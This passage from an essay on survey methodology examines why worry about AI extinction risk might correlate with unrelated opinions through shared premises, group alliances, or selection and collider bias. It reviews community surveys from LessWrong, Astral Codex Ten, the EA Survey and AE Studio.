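| Gay marriage | 40.8% | 7.0% | 96% |
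| Gay adoption | 30.4% | 3.8% | 80% |

By contrast, holding egalitarianism constant reduced the combined effect of the group attitudes on views about these policies by at most 16%. Once Pinsof knew which groups a person liked, he learned little more about her policy views from her general belief in equality.

The comparison was somewhat lopsided, however, because it compared three or four measures of group attitudes with one short scale, and some of those measures were closely related to the policies themselves. Feelings about Barack Obama were the strongest predictor of support for the Affordable Care Act, his best-known law, but some people presumably liked Obama because of the law. A single survey also cannot show that allegiance came first, since a person may like a party because it shares her values.

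Brandt and Cassario take up this last difficulty in *Distinguishing between Worldview Conflict and Shared Alliances*, one of eleven commentaries on the 2023 article. Perhaps people dislike groups whose values conflict with their own, and political alliances merely follow. Using the same election study, Brandt and Cassario measured how much more Republicans disliked each of sixteen groups than Democrats did. They then tried to predict this gap from how conservative the group seems to Americans, a measure of values, and from Donald Trump's share of the group's vote, a measure of alliance. The two predictors did about equally well, with correlations of −0.84 and −0.81.

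The two predictors failed on different groups, though. Americans think of Muslims as fairly conservative, so a clash of values should make Democrats dislike them more than Republicans do. Republicans dislike them more, which makes sense if dislike depends on party, since most Muslims vote Democratic. Perceived values were the better predictor for feminists, labour unions and the rich. When Brandt and Cassario put both predictors into one model, each still helped predict dislike, but they don't claim to have shown causation.

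There is also some evidence that values come before allegiance. One study that followed people over time found that egalitarian attitudes preceded party identification. Pinsof and colleagues reply that the study's scale partly measures feelings about particular groups. They may be right, but if every measure of values is treated as a measure of allegiance, no result could count against the theory.

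Alliance theory implies that people's concern about AI depends partly on who builds it, who suffers from it and who issues the warnings. An illustrator who regards AI companies as enemies might welcome talk of extinction as an attack on them, or reject it as advertising for their products. To predict her reaction from the theory, researchers would need to know whether she counts the people issuing the warnings as allies.

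Transitivity also gives people who want limits on AI a reason to choose their allies carefully. Some of them oppose an alliance with the political left because they expect left-wing allies to demand their support on many unrelated controversies. If they formed the alliance and met those demands, the resulting belief cluster would not come from any argument about AI.

### Essentialist and social theories of left and right

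The historian Hyrum Lewis and the political scientist Verlan Lewis reach a similar conclusion in *The Myth of Left and Right* (2023). They contrast two theories of why opinions on taxes, abortion, guns and foreign policy come in two packages. According to the essentialist theory, each side's positions on all the issues follow from its view on a single question, such as whether to welcome or resist change. According to the social theory, the positions have nothing in common except that the same team holds them. People join a team because of their family, their friends or one issue they care about, then learn the other positions from their teammates.

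Either theory could explain why a survey taken today finds two packages, but they predict different results at other times and places. If the packages have an essence, their contents should stay fairly stable, and people who have never learned which side holds which view should still combine the same views. If the social theory is right, the contents should change when a side changes its position, and views should cluster most tightly among people who keep track of what their side thinks. The Lewises argue that history supports the social theory, since parties have reversed their positions on issues such as trade while many of their supporters kept using the same ideological labels.

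They also warn that it is easy to invent an essence after the fact. Someone could explain Nora's opinions as openness to new things, because she welcomes immigrants and takes strange technologies seriously. If she opposed immigration instead, the same person could call her wary of large, irreversible changes and cite her fear of AI as further evidence.

The contrast between the essentialist and social theories is probably too sharp for opinions about AI. Even in the same person, the essentialist theory could explain why views on cryonics and extinction risk go together, since they share premises, and the social theory could explain why views on immigration and extinction risk do.

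### Numeracy and the climate

If opinions are signs of membership, skill at reasoning might widen disagreement between groups. Dan Kahan, a law professor at Yale, and his colleagues tested this in 2012 with a survey of 1,540 American adults. They asked respondents to rate the risk from climate change from 0 to 10, and tested their basic scientific knowledge and their numeracy, the ability to work with quantities and probabilities. They also measured cultural outlook on two scales, and mainly compared "hierarchical individualists", who respect authority and dislike interference with business, with "egalitarian communitarians", who distrust industry and favour collective solutions.

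People who scored higher on scientific knowledge and numeracy were slightly less worried about climate change, with correlations of −0.05 and −0.09 respectively. They should have been more worried if people dismissed climate change because they didn't understand the science. These weak overall correlations combined two opposite trends, since higher scores went with more concern among egalitarian communitarians and less concern among hierarchical individualists. The two groups therefore differed most among their most numerate members.

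Kahan's explanation is that one person's opinion about the climate has almost no effect on the climate but can greatly affect how her friends treat her. She therefore benefits from holding the view that suits her group, and someone who is good with numbers is better at finding reasons for that view. Psychologists call this politically motivated reasoning.

The psychologists Ben Tappin, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand have a simpler explanation for many findings of this kind. Members of different groups usually start with different beliefs about the facts, which can lead them to read the same evidence differently even if group loyalty plays no part. Suppose Nora thinks a claim is 90% likely and Paul thinks it is 10% likely, and an unfamiliar laboratory reports that the claim is true. Both think the laboratory is equally likely to be good, meaning it gets such questions right 90% of the time,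 or bad, meaning its reports are coin flips. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, Nora should now be 62% confident that the laboratory is good, and Paul only 26%. A reader who couldn't follow the calculation might not change her opinion of the laboratory. More numerate people could therefore disagree more about the evidence even if everyone were trying to find the truth.

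In three studies published in 2021, Tappin, Pennycook and Rand asked people for their prior beliefs before showing them new evidence. Political identity affected how people judged the evidence even when those prior beliefs were held constant. But the effect of identity was no stronger among people who did better on tests of reasoning, while the effect of prior beliefs usually was. The results support an influence of group identity, but not the claim that people who reason better are more partisan in how they judge evidence.

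Even controlling for prior beliefs can mislead, because if people got those beliefs from their group, the control removes part of identity's effect. Kahan's climate study also surveyed people only once, so it can't show whether numeracy drove the groups apart or whether, for instance, numerate people read more of what their own side writes. A survey that found numerate people more divided about AI would have the same problem.

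### The Dial of Progress

In 2023, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz proposed a theory of this kind about AI itself. He was puzzled that the economist Tyler Cowen and the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, both of whom he admired, had made what he considered very poor arguments against worrying about AI. He guessed that they saw public debate as a contest over a single "Dial of Progress". Turning the dial up would make it easier to build houses, generate power, do science and develop AI, and turning it down would restrict all of these together.

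Someone who sees politics this way judges a warning about AI by whether it moves the public toward progress or toward restriction. By this reasoning, the ideal policy might be to allow progress nearly everywhere, with a narrow exception for technologies that could kill everyone. But if the public can't handle that distinction, the exception will become one more reason to restrict everything, so the right response is to cheer for progress and attack the warning, whether or not it is accurate.

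Mowshowitz was thinking of an earlier exchange about COVID. In March 2020 Robin Hanson proposed deliberately infecting some young people while keeping them isolated. Cowen likened this to the loose Dutch lockdown, and Hanson protested that isolation was an essential part of his plan. Cowen replied that governments can send the public only very blunt messages, so the two policies would be the same in practice. Cowen therefore stated his view of public debate himself, at least for the pandemic. In extending it to AI, Mowshowitz is inferring the motives of a couple of prominent writers, not those of the wider public.

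The dial would link opinions about AI to opinions about housing and energy. This looks like taking sides, but it can also be read as a shared premise about how politics works. Someone who sincerely believes that restrictions spread from one field to another has a reason to resist AI warnings, housing regulations and limits on nuclear power alike.

People's views on measures that could not spread can help separate the two readings. A person who only fears that restrictions will spread should welcome privately funded safety research, while a person who dislikes everyone on the other side might object even to that. Mowshowitz says that Cowen had supported such private technical work, which fits the shared-premise reading. On either reading, the dial explains what people say in public better than what they believe. Someone might privately put the risk of extinction at 5% and still mock those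 who mention it, and researchers who collected only his posts would count him as unconcerned.

Mowshowitz is an exception to the package he describes. Given any realistic choice, he would turn the dial all the way up, yet he fears that AI could cause extinction. He thought the single-dial model was incomplete but partly true, and he proposed bargains between the two sides. In one, people worried about extinction would campaign harder for progress on housing, energy, immigration and science, and advocates of progress would focus more on those subjects and less on dismissing the risk. Such a bargain could create a link between fear of AI and support for immigration.

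### The TESCREAL dispute

The philosopher Émile Torres and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru place people with opposite views on AI risk in the same camp. Their acronym TESCREAL stands for seven movements:

- transhumanism, which aims to enhance human beings with technology;
- Extropianism, an early organised form of transhumanism;
- singularitarianism, the expectation that runaway progress in AI will transform the world;
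- cosmism, which looks forward to minds merging with machines and spreading through space;
- Rationalism, the movement around LessWrong;
- effective altruism;
- longtermism, which gives great moral weight to the far future.

Torres argued in Truthdig's *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares* (2023) that the seven movements form one bundle because each grew out of earlier ones, the same people shaped several of them, and their communities have always overlapped. For example, Yudkowsky took part in the Extropian movement before founding LessWrong, and effective altruism developed partly among LessWrong's readers. The members also hope that advanced technology will bring abundance, immortality and the settlement of space. Those who fear AI and those who want to speed it up disagree mainly about whether it will deliver this future or destroy humanity. Torres, a former longtermist,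 regards the worldview as dangerous and traces it to eugenics.

Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, grants that the people labelled "TESCREAL" do share some beliefs. Yudkowsky wants to halt AI research and Andreessen thinks delay would cause deaths, but both assume that human minds aren't unique, that the future will soon become very strange, and that AI will help determine how it goes. A medieval peasant who heard American politicians argue would likewise notice that both parties believe in elections and the right to criticise rulers.

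But Brennan accuses Torres of confusing the premises of a debate with the beliefs of the people in it. Plenty of effective altruists worry about advanced AI without accepting transhumanism or Extropianism. Members have an expression, "getting off the crazy train", for the point at which someone stops following an argument to its stranger conclusions, and that point differs from person to person. Some work on preventing engineered pandemics and give a fifth of their salary to buy malaria nets. Others accept the argument about AI risk but deny that a larger population of worse-off people could be better than a smaller, happier one. Brennan adds that many people in the technology industry, including some who build AI, have never heard of any of these movements.

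Brennan also thinks the underlying disagreement is about facts. A person who expects AI to threaten human survival within thirty years will worry about AI, and a person who doesn't may worry more about climate change, whatever either thinks about the far future. Brennan probably overstates this, because moral views can still affect how much someone cares about a small risk. But if Brennan is even partly right, the other opinions in the bundle are a poor guide to whether someone worries about AI risk.

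Torres has since denied claiming that everyone in the bundle thinks alike, and now counts someone as a TESCREAList only if they want humanity to create some kind of "posthuman" successor. Globaia, which summarised Gebru and Torres's 2024 paper for general readers, notes that not everyone associated with these ideologies holds all the views, and that the paper is about what drives the race to build artificial general intelligence, AI that could match people across most tasks. The paper's claim about that race is historical. It could be true even if opinions within the seven movements were barely correlated, because a founder's beliefs can set a company's goal without spreading to the employees.

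Finding the same people linked to several ideologies is weaker evidence that the beliefs go together than it looks. In the 2023 article, Torres counts anyone linked to more than one of the ideologies as a TESCREAList and names people such as Yudkowsky, Elon Musk and Sam Altman. Suppose that each of 10,000 people has a 10% chance of holding each of seven views, and that holding one doesn't change the chance of holding another. About 1,500 of them would hold two or more. A critic could compile a long list of their names, even though knowing one of a person's views wouldn't help predict the other six. To find out whether the seven views go together, a researcher would have to ask a broad group of people, including those who hold only one or none, about each view separately.

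Belonging to the bundle is almost certainly only weakly linked to views on AI risk, since the bundle includes both Yudkowsky and Andreessen. If we know that someone belongs to it, we may be able to infer that she has a strong opinion about AI, but not which opinion.

The label may still affect what people believe. Gebru and Torres introduced it for people they consider dangerous, and many of those people take it as an insult. Andreessen had "TESCREAList" in his Twitter profile for a while. If people who had little to do with each other learn from the insult that they have a common enemy, alliance theory implies that they will start to defend one another and perhaps to agree more.

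### Where the two explanations part and where they meet

Group membership can create a noticeable cluster of opinions only if the groups differ quite sharply on both subjects. Suppose that 68% of one group and 32% of another, equally large group fear extinction from AI, and that the same percentages hold some opinion on an unrelated subject. If the two opinions are uncorrelated within each group, they correlate at about 0.13 across both groups, the figure used as an example earlier. A split of 60% to 40% on each question would yield only 0.04. The correlation should vanish when researchers compare only members of the same group. The arithmetic is the same if people joined a group because they already held both opinions, so for identity to be the cause, members must change their views after joining.

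The direction of the correlation should also depend on local alliances. In a country where the main anti-immigration party campaigned against AI, people who feared AI should tend to want fewer immigrants. If the views came from a shared premise instead, we would have no reason to expect the correlation to reverse between countries. And if the writers Nora trusts changed their minds about immigration, she should follow them without changing her estimate of extinction risk. Experiments that vary who endorses a position can test more directly whether people follow those they trust. Shared identity gives no reason to expect opinions to cluster on a question that no group cares about.

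Some observations fit both explanations. Both imply that opinions should be more tightly connected among people who pay close attention, either because those people have thought the arguments through or because they know what their side believes. Trust in allies could also fall under either explanation, since it is a way of reasoning whose results depend on whom a person associates with.

The two can work in sequence. Nora may have picked up expected-value reasoning because people on the forum admire it, and then sincerely applied it to extinction risk. If a researcher asked why she worries about AI, she would give the argument and not mention the forum. Holding the premise constant would then weaken the correlation between belonging to her group and worrying about AI, even though she got the premise from the group.

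## Correlations produced by who joins and who answers

The third explanation is selection: two opinions can correlate because an unusual mix of people joined a group or answered a survey, even if no premise or loyalty connects the opinions. Shared reasoning and shared identity instead explain the correlation by what happens in people's minds.

### Libertarians who want to regulate AI

Some libertarians want governments to regulate AI, although they distrust regulation almost everywhere else. A LessWrong post, *Who is advocating for regulations?*, explains why these views can be consistent. Regulation often slows technology down, which libertarians usually see as a drawback. But a libertarian who expects AI to kill everyone may want the delay, because it gives researchers more time to make AI safe. The post also reports an impression that, among people who campaign for regulation because they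 fear extinction, the libertarians were more pessimistic than the rest, though the pattern wasn't very strong.

This surprised one commenter, who then realised that Berkson's paradox could explain it. People are more willing to campaign for AI regulation if they worry about AI, and less willing if they hold libertarian principles. A libertarian therefore has to be very worried to join, while someone with no objection to regulation may join with milder worries. Libertarian campaigners could then be more worried than other campaigners, even if libertarians in general worry no more than anyone else.

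Suppose that a population of 1,000 people contains equal numbers of each combination, and that a group campaigning for regulation recruits from it at these invented rates:

| Type of person | Number in the population | Chance of joining | Members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-libertarian, unworried | 250 | 20% | 50 |
| Non-libertarian, worried | 250 | 60% | 150 |
| Libertarian, unworried | 250 | 0% | 0 |
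| Libertarian, worried | 250 | 40% | 100 |

In the population, half of the libertarians are worried and so are half of the others, so the correlation is zero. Among the 300 members, all the libertarians are worried but only 75% of the others are, so the correlation is about 0.32, even though nobody changed their mind. A researcher who surveyed only the group might still look for a libertarian premise that leads to fear of AI, and could probably think of a plausible one.

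Another participant in the discussion agreed that the paradox might contribute, but thought libertarians in the field were more pessimistic whether or not they called for regulation. That may be true, though people who work on AI risk are also a selected group.

### When joining creates a correlation

Statisticians call a common effect of two things a "collider", because two arrows meet there in a causal diagram. In the example, joining the group is a collider. A confounder is a common cause. Elwert and Winship (2014), in *Endogenous Selection Bias*, warn sociologists that collider bias can be hard to recognise in practice.

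For yes-or-no traits that are unrelated in the population, Nguyen, Dafoe and Ogburn (2016), in *The Magnitude and Direction of Collider Bias for Binary Variables*, derive the size and direction of the correlation among those who join. Let p₁₁ be the chance of joining for people with both traits, p₀₀ for people with neither, and p₁₀ and p₀₁ for people with only the first or only the second. The correlation among members has the same sign as

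p₁₁p₀₀ − p₁₀p₀₁

For the libertarian group this is 0.4 × 0.2 − 0 × 0.6 = 0.08, so the correlation is positive. It would be zero if worry multiplied everyone's chance of joining by the same factor. For example, if libertarians joined at 10% when unworried and 30% when worried, worry would triple the chance of joining for libertarians and non-libertarians alike, and 75% of the members from each group would be worried. If the rates for libertarians were 10% and 20%, only 67% of libertarian members would be worried, and the correlation would be negative. The commenter's story about reluctant libertarians fits all three sets of numbers, so we can't tell the direction of the correlation from the story alone. Joseph Berkson's 1946 example had the same ambiguity. Diabetes and inflammation of the gallbladder can both put a person in hospital, and among patients the two may correlate positively or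 negatively, depending on how people come to be in the hospital sample.

A forum that people join for several reasons will often show negative correlations between those reasons. In a hypothetical population of 10,000 people, 20% fear extinction from AI and 20% are interested in cryonics, with no link between the two. A forum that covers both subjects attracts 1% of people with neither trait, 10% of those with one, and 19% of those with both. Among the forum's members, 32% of the cryonics enthusiasts fear extinction, compared with 71% of the others, and the correlation between the two traits is −0.39. If a real forum recruits like this and its members still show a positive correlation, the correlation in the wider population is probably stronger than the one on the forum.

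A small difference in joining rates can produce the positive correlation that a belief cluster needs. Suppose there are 4,000 people, 1,000 for each combination of fearing extinction or not and wanting more immigration or not. People like Nora, who hold both views, and people like Paul, who hold neither, find allies on the forum, and 13% of them join. People who hold only one of the views find fewer allies, and 10% of them join. The correlation among members is 0.13. Departures have the same effect, for instance when users leave a Reddit community because they agree with only half of what it stands for.

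The distortion is usually much smaller when the combination of two traits has no effect on participation beyond their separate effects. In *Collider scope*, Munafò, Tilling and colleagues (2017) simulated a study that recruited about 500,000 people out of nine million. Two traits each affected participation, and a genetic score correlated with one of them at up to 0.30. The score had no link with the other trait in the population, but a spurious link of at most 0.008 of a standard deviation appeared among participants. This was easy to detect with half a million participants. In a survey of about 6,000 people, like the Astral Codex Ten survey, it would be indistinguishable from chance error, which is 0.013.

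Munafò and colleagues also found what looks like a real case in a long-running study of families in south-west England. Among about 7,000 mothers, a genetic score for smoking had no relationship with having a degree. Researchers had chosen a sub-sample of participants because they had given DNA samples at several times, and this group had proportionally fewer smokers and more graduates. Among the 791 mothers in the sub-sample with data, each standard-deviation increase in the smoking score was associated with 20% higher odds of having a degree. The evidence is only moderately strong (p = 0.03), so chance may have contributed.

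### How a community can hide a correlation

Selection can also make a real correlation disappear. Scott Alexander gives an example in Astral Codex Ten's *Selection Bias Is A Fact Of Life, Not An Excuse For Rejecting Internet Surveys* (2022). At a good college, family income may be unrelated to obesity, since most students are fairly well off and eat in the same cafeteria. Across the United States, poorer people are more likely to be obese. The college result is no reason to doubt the national pattern, because the college has too few poor students to show it.

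The same thing, known as restriction of range, happens to opinions about AI in a community where nearly everyone is worried. If people joined only because of how worried they were, and the relationship is a straight line with even scatter around it, the correlation among members is

r′ = rk / √(1 − r² + r²k²)

where r is the correlation in the public and k is the spread of worry among members divided by its spread in the public. Suppose worry correlates with some distant opinion at 0.30 in the public, where its standard deviation is 2.5 points on a ten-point scale. On a forum where the standard deviation is only 1 point, k is 0.4 and the correlation falls to 0.12. A survey of 100 members could easily miss it.

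Researchers can detect the problem by comparing the spread of answers among members and non-members. They can also compare slopes, because under the same assumptions each extra point of worry goes with the same change in the other opinion among members as among the public, even though the correlation is lower among members. Asking a more precise question also helps, because members who all tick "very concerned" may give probabilities of extinction anywhere from 5% to 95%.

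### Confounders and shared reading lists

Age could be a confounder if younger people are less religious and also hear more about AI. Occupation, sex and education could be confounders too, if programmers and nurses, men and women, or graduates and non-graduates differ both in how seriously they take AI and in what they think of business regulation. Country could be another, and it is easy to overlook in an online survey. Pooling respondents from two countries that differ on both questions creates a correlation even if the opinions are unrelated within each country.

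The usual way to check for confounding is to compare people of the same age, sex, education, occupation and country, or to hold these constant with a partial correlation. If a confounder is responsible, the correlation should shrink. Broad categories remove only part of the confounding, since "under 40" includes both 20-year-olds and 39-year-olds.

But researchers shouldn't control for everything they have measured. Griffith, Morris and colleagues (2020), in *Collider bias undermines our understanding of COVID-19 disease risk and severity*, explain that controlling for a common cause removes bias, while controlling for a common effect can create it. Occupation might be either, since some people take AI seriously because they write software, and others took a job in AI safety because they were already worried.

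Community membership can also be either a confounder or a collider. If a forum shaped both of Nora's opinions, membership is a confounder, and comparing members only with other members removes its effect. But it is a collider if her opinions led her to join, and the same comparison can then create a correlation, as it did among the campaigners for regulation. This weakens one test of the shared-identity explanation, which predicts that a correlation between groups should disappear within each group. Selective joining could maintain a correlation within groups even if identity had caused the original difference. Careful control for age and education doesn't remove this distortion, because selection can bias a result even after researchers have dealt with confounding, as the medical primer *Causal Inference in Clinical Research* points out.

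Shared reading is another possible common cause. Suppose Nora read a series of essays that defended cryonics in one chapter and warned about AI in another, and both persuaded her. If many people had read the same essays, the two opinions would correlate in a sample that included readers and non-readers. This could happen even if neither argument depended on the other and Nora had never met another reader. She would have no reason to adopt opinions that the essayist held but never defended, but someone who identified with the essayist's followers might adopt them.

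Researchers can test for this by asking people what they have read and comparing those who have read about the same amount. They can also ask for an opinion on a distant topic that the essays never mention, which reading them shouldn't affect. Recruiting from several sources also helps, because a correlation that appears only among people recruited through one blog may come from that blog's essays or from how it attracts readers. But people choose what to read partly because of what they already believe, so holding reading constant carries the same risk as holding membership constant.

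### People who agree with everything

Questionnaires can create correlations by themselves, because some people tend to agree with any statement (agreement bias, or acquiescence). Suppose 1,000 people must agree or disagree with two statements, one that AI could cause human extinction and one that their country should admit more immigrants. If 200 people agree with everything, and the other 800 are evenly and independently divided on both statements, the two answers will correlate at 0.17.

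The remedy is to balance the wording by giving a random half of the respondents a reversed version of the second statement, that the country should admit fewer immigrants, and scoring it in reverse. The correlation is −0.17 in that half and zero over the whole sample. A real link would have the same sign in both halves. Hurried readers sometimes miss the reversal, so asking respondents to choose between two opposite statements may work better.

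Some people similarly give high numbers to everything on a rating scale. This habit could account for part of the average correlation of 0.48 that Travis M. found among sixteen AI-related concerns, but it wouldn't explain why those concerns were unrelated to political alignment.

### People who never answer

Most online surveys reach only a fraction of the people they are about, and even a large survey of AI researchers got a response rate of only about 15%. Alexander argues in the same post that selection ruins estimates of how common something is but only sometimes ruins correlations. For example, if the potassium in bananas made people cleverer, it should do so for students and non-students alike, so a survey of only students could still show the correlation.

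The formula from Nguyen and colleagues supports him in one kind of case. Suppose 10% of a community fears extinction, and those people are three times as likely as the others to answer a survey, whatever they think about immigration. They will make up 25% of the respondents, so the survey will overstate how common the fear is. But the odds ratio between fear of extinction and views on immigration will still be correct. This ratio compares the odds of holding one opinion among people who hold the other with the odds among people who don't. The odds ratio will be biased when the effect of one opinion on responding depends on the other. For example, a worried reader who agrees with a blog's politics may answer its survey, while an equally worried reader who dislikes its politics may ignore it.

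Survey researchers usually adjust for non-response by weighting, which gives more influence to groups that answered too rarely. Bailey (2018), in *Designing Surveys to Account for Endogenous Non-Response*, warns that weighting can't correct for unmeasured reasons for not answering and may make the bias worse. For example, if few people without degrees answer a survey about AI, and those few are unusually worried, giving their answers more weight increases the error. Bailey wants surveys to collect the information needed to model non-response directly. One way is to randomly choose who gets extra reminders or a larger payment. If the group with more encouragement responds more often and its answers show a different correlation, response probably depends on the opinions themselves.

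Rethink Priorities' *Methodology* describes how the organisation dealt with the problem in its 2020 survey of effective altruists. Respondents came from many sources, which attracted different people. Men made up 59% of those who used a shared link, but 83% of those who had signed up by email in the previous survey. The organisation had no reliable count of the movement's members to weight the results towards, so it relied on sensitivity analysis, checking how much each result changed with the source, with how involved respondents were, and with how long they took to respond. Response time is useful here because people who take a long time or need many reminders probably resemble those who never answer.

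If a correlation changes between sources in such a check, it may be affected by who joined or answered. In data from a British COVID symptom-tracking app, users who took ACE inhibitors, a blood-pressure drug, were twice as likely as others to report an infection. Among users who had been tested, those taking the drug appeared slightly less likely to be infected. Griffith and colleagues think the simplest explanation is that different kinds of people ended up in the two samples. A correlation that stays the same across sources is less informative, because every source may attract people in the same way.

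### When nobody knows the rule for joining

Weighting requires an estimate of how likely each kind of person is to join or answer. Researchers can get one from a larger representative sample that includes both members and non-members. Readers of a specialist forum are too rare for this. If one adult in a thousand reads LessWrong, a panel of 10,000 will contain about ten readers. Munafò and colleagues note that weighting is impossible when a survey has no information about the people who did not take part.

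Comparing members' average opinions with the public's can also fail to reveal a spurious correlation. In the example where 13% of people like Nora and Paul joined the forum and 10% of the others did, half of the members feared extinction and half wanted more immigration, as in the population. The comparison would have shown no difference, even though the two opinions had a spurious correlation of 0.13 among members.

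Sensitivity analysis can still show what selection rule would be needed to produce a given correlation. In the Nora and Paul example, if a is the joining rate for people who hold both views or neither, and b is the rate for people who hold only one, the correlation among members is (a − b)/(a + b). A correlation of 0.13 requires a to be 1.3 times b, which is easy to believe. The correlation of 0.385 that Joshi reports between views on illegal immigration and gun control would require a to be 2.25 times b. These ratios give a rough idea of which findings selection could plausibly explain, but only if the assumed form of the rule is right. When Griffith and colleagues tried a range of simple rules on a reported link between smoking and COVID, 40% of the rules produced at least a twofold spurious effect in either direction.

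Balanced wording works whatever the selection rule is, since the researcher controls the questionnaire. Looking for correlations that shouldn't exist also works under any rule. For example, slow readers probably need more motivation to join a forum full of long essays. If reading speed is unrelated to fear of AI in the public, but the forum's slow readers are more frightened than its fast readers, selection is the likely reason. This check can reveal a distortion but can't correct it.

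The most direct check is to ask a random sample of the public the same questions. Apart from bias caused by people who don't respond, this measures the correlation in the public even if researchers don't know why people join forums. If the correlation is much stronger in the forum, the forum may have attracted people who already held both opinions, or participating may have led members to hold them together. To tell which, researchers would need to know what members believed before they joined.

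## Surveys of online communities and AI researchers

Nora and Paul's forum is invented, but similar real websites regularly survey their readers. The organisers ask the same people about religion, politics, cryonics and the future, so they collect much of the data needed to test the regular reader's guess. But they mostly publish overall figures, such as the share of atheists, and don't report whether the members who worry most about AI differ from the rest on immigration or religion.

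The newest polls ask only about AI. *Community Polls on Alignment Controversies II* (Brazilek, Woodward and Tidmarsh, 2026) invited forum readers to answer questions that 14 alignment researchers, including Scott Alexander, had already answered. (Alignment is the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend.) The answers might show which opinions about alignment go together, but not whether any of them go with opinions on other subjects.

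### The LessWrong census

Volunteers have run a census of LessWrong's readers, on and off, since 2009. It drew 3,083 responses in 2016 but only 279 in 2024. Of the 258 people who chose a political label in 2024, 36% picked "liberal", 28% "libertarian", 18% "social democrat" and 5% "conservative". On religion, 78% called themselves atheists and 9% theists.

In the 2024 census, 13 people (5%) chose "conservative". Respondents' estimates of the risk of a global catastrophe had a standard deviation of 33 percentage points in the 2023 census. With that much spread, chance alone would typically put the average of 13 conservatives about 9 points away from the average of the other 245 respondents. A researcher could be confident of a real difference only if the gap were 18 points or more, and so could miss quite a large difference in the 2024 data.

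The 2023 census had 558 respondents and covered opinions less closely related to AI. People rated twenty statements, mostly about politics and society, from 1 (disagree) to 5 (agree). They were divided on whether a "woke culture" has taken over academia (an average of 3.2) and mostly agreed that climate science is critically important (3.9). None of the statements was about immigration. Respondents also described their religion and their plans for cryonics, and estimated how much they had read of the Sequences, Yudkowsky's long series of essays setting out his ideas. About 38% said they had read all or nearly all of the series. A researcher could use these estimates to compare only people who have read about the same amount, and so check whether shared reading explains a correlation.

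The questions about AI are less suitable. Respondents guessed when AI would match human experts at intellectual tasks, but no question was specifically about extinction. The closest was the census's old question about global catastrophes of every kind. Its heading suggested giving the probability of a catastrophe, but its text specified the probability of avoiding one. If a quarter of the respondents followed the heading and the rest followed the text, the reversed answers would cut any correlation with another opinion roughly in half.

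Anyone can still try the test, because the organiser published the individual answers of everyone who didn't opt out. A better dataset may follow, since in *2025 unofficial lw community census request for comments* (2025) the organiser set aside seven questions for politics and fifteen for probabilities, and planned to release the data in late January 2026.

### Astral Codex Ten

The Astral Codex Ten surveys are about twenty times larger than the latest LessWrong census. According to *ACX Survey Results 2025*, about 5,500 of that year's respondents agreed to share their answers, which Alexander posted as a spreadsheet. To protect privacy, he rounded ages to the nearest ten years and deleted the detailed question on ethnicity, along with some political questions that people might get into trouble for answering honestly. Those political questions may cover the opinions unrelated to AI that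 a researcher would most like to have. Alexander will consider requests for the fuller data from anyone who explains why they need it.

The large sample makes small minorities easier to study. In 2025, 7.4% of respondents gave Donald Trump a favourable rating (4 or 5 out of 5), up from 4.3% the year before. If everyone answered the question, 7.4% is about 440 people. If risk estimates had the same 33-point spread as on LessWrong, the chance error in comparing this group with everyone else would be about 1.6 points, against 9 points for LessWrong's conservatives.

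Two years of data would also help rule out chance findings, which Alexander's calibration analysis could not do. Astral Codex Ten's *ACX Survey Results 2024* (2024) came with a public file of about the same size, from 5,981 respondents. A researcher could search the 2024 answers for correlations with AI-risk concern, write down the strongest, and check only those in the 2025 answers. Many of the same readers probably took part in both years, so a confirmed correlation would still apply only to this readership.

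The highlights Alexander published in 2025 don't compare views on AI risk with views on anything else, but one of them suggests that what people read on a site can be a poor guide to its members' opinions. The comments on his posts about crime seemed to Alexander to be full of people demanding tougher punishment. Yet 86% of the survey's respondents wanted no jail time for a first-time shoplifter, and 66% wanted a month or less even for someone caught ten times. The regular reader who guessed Nora's opinions may have been thinking of the forum's most talkative members.

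### The Effective Altruism Survey

Rethink Priorities published its *EA Survey 2024* as a series, with separate posts on demographics and cause prioritisation, meaning which problems people think deserve the most resources. In the demographics post, 70% of respondents leaned left, 12% placed themselves in the centre, 7% were libertarians and 4.5% leaned right. Respondents were split much more evenly by diet. About a quarter were vegan, about a quarter were omnivores, 24% were cutting down on meat and 20% were vegetarian.

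These totals can't reveal a correlation, but they do limit how large one could be. Take an opinion that splits the respondents in half, and a smaller group that makes up a share p of them. Even if every member of the smaller group is on the same side of the split, the correlation can't be stronger than

r = √(p / (1 − p))

Suppose half of the respondents consider AI risk a top priority. Because only 4.5% lean right, the correlation between leaning right and prioritising AI risk must then fall between −0.22 and 0.22. A researcher who found a weak correlation might therefore overlook a sharp difference between the few right-leaning members and everyone else. The correlation with being vegan could reach almost 0.6, so diet is a better distant opinion to test in this community than party politics. However, people who extend moral concern to animals may also share some premises with people who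 extend it to future generations.

A group's share of respondents can also rise while its numbers fall. The share of centre-left respondents rose in 2024, but a reader of the results calculated that about 40% fewer people had answered than in 2022 and that the number of centre-left respondents had fallen by about 300. The larger share therefore doesn't show that the movement was attracting moderates.

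### AE Studio's two samples

In 2024 AE Studio, a technology company that also works on alignment, surveyed about 250 effective altruists and 125 alignment researchers. It recruited them through posts on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, and donated $40 to charity for each eligible response. Unlike the community surveys, AE Studio's questionnaires combined standard scales of personality and moral values with questions about AI. The company released the anonymous answers and a tool for analysing them.

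About 80% of the effective altruists and 55% of the alignment researchers leaned left. Only two effective altruists and four alignment researchers called themselves conservatives, too few for a comparison. Both groups gave little weight to tradition and authority. Effective altruists scored higher on compassion, and AE Studio reported that alignment researchers scored higher on liberty, a scale that covers personal freedom and resistance to government control.

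The evidence for the difference in compassion is stronger than for the difference in liberty. AE Studio used a Mann-Whitney test, which pairs every member of one group with every member of the other and counts how often one side scores higher. Groups of 250 and 125 make 31,250 pairs, so if the groups don't differ, this count, called U, should be near half of that, or 15,625. For compassion, U was 8,349, which means the effective altruist scored higher in about 73% of pairs. For liberty, U was 16,035, very close to the value for identical groups, yet AE Studio gave a p-value of about zero. The liberty U and its p-value can both be right only if the analysis included clearly fewer people than the headline group sizes of 250 and 125.

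Even a reliable difference between these groups might have little to do with AI. The alignment sample was 84% male and mostly under 30, while the other was 60% male and mostly over 30. Women score higher on compassion in many personality studies, so the samples' different shares of women could explain some of the gap.

AE Studio also trained a random forest, a program that combines many simple decision trees, to predict opinions about alignment within the alignment sample from researchers' personality and moral values. This comes closer to testing for a belief cluster. The predictions were more accurate than chance. For the statement "I currently support pausing or dramatically slowing AI development", which more than 60% agreed with, the most useful predictor was a person's score on liberty.

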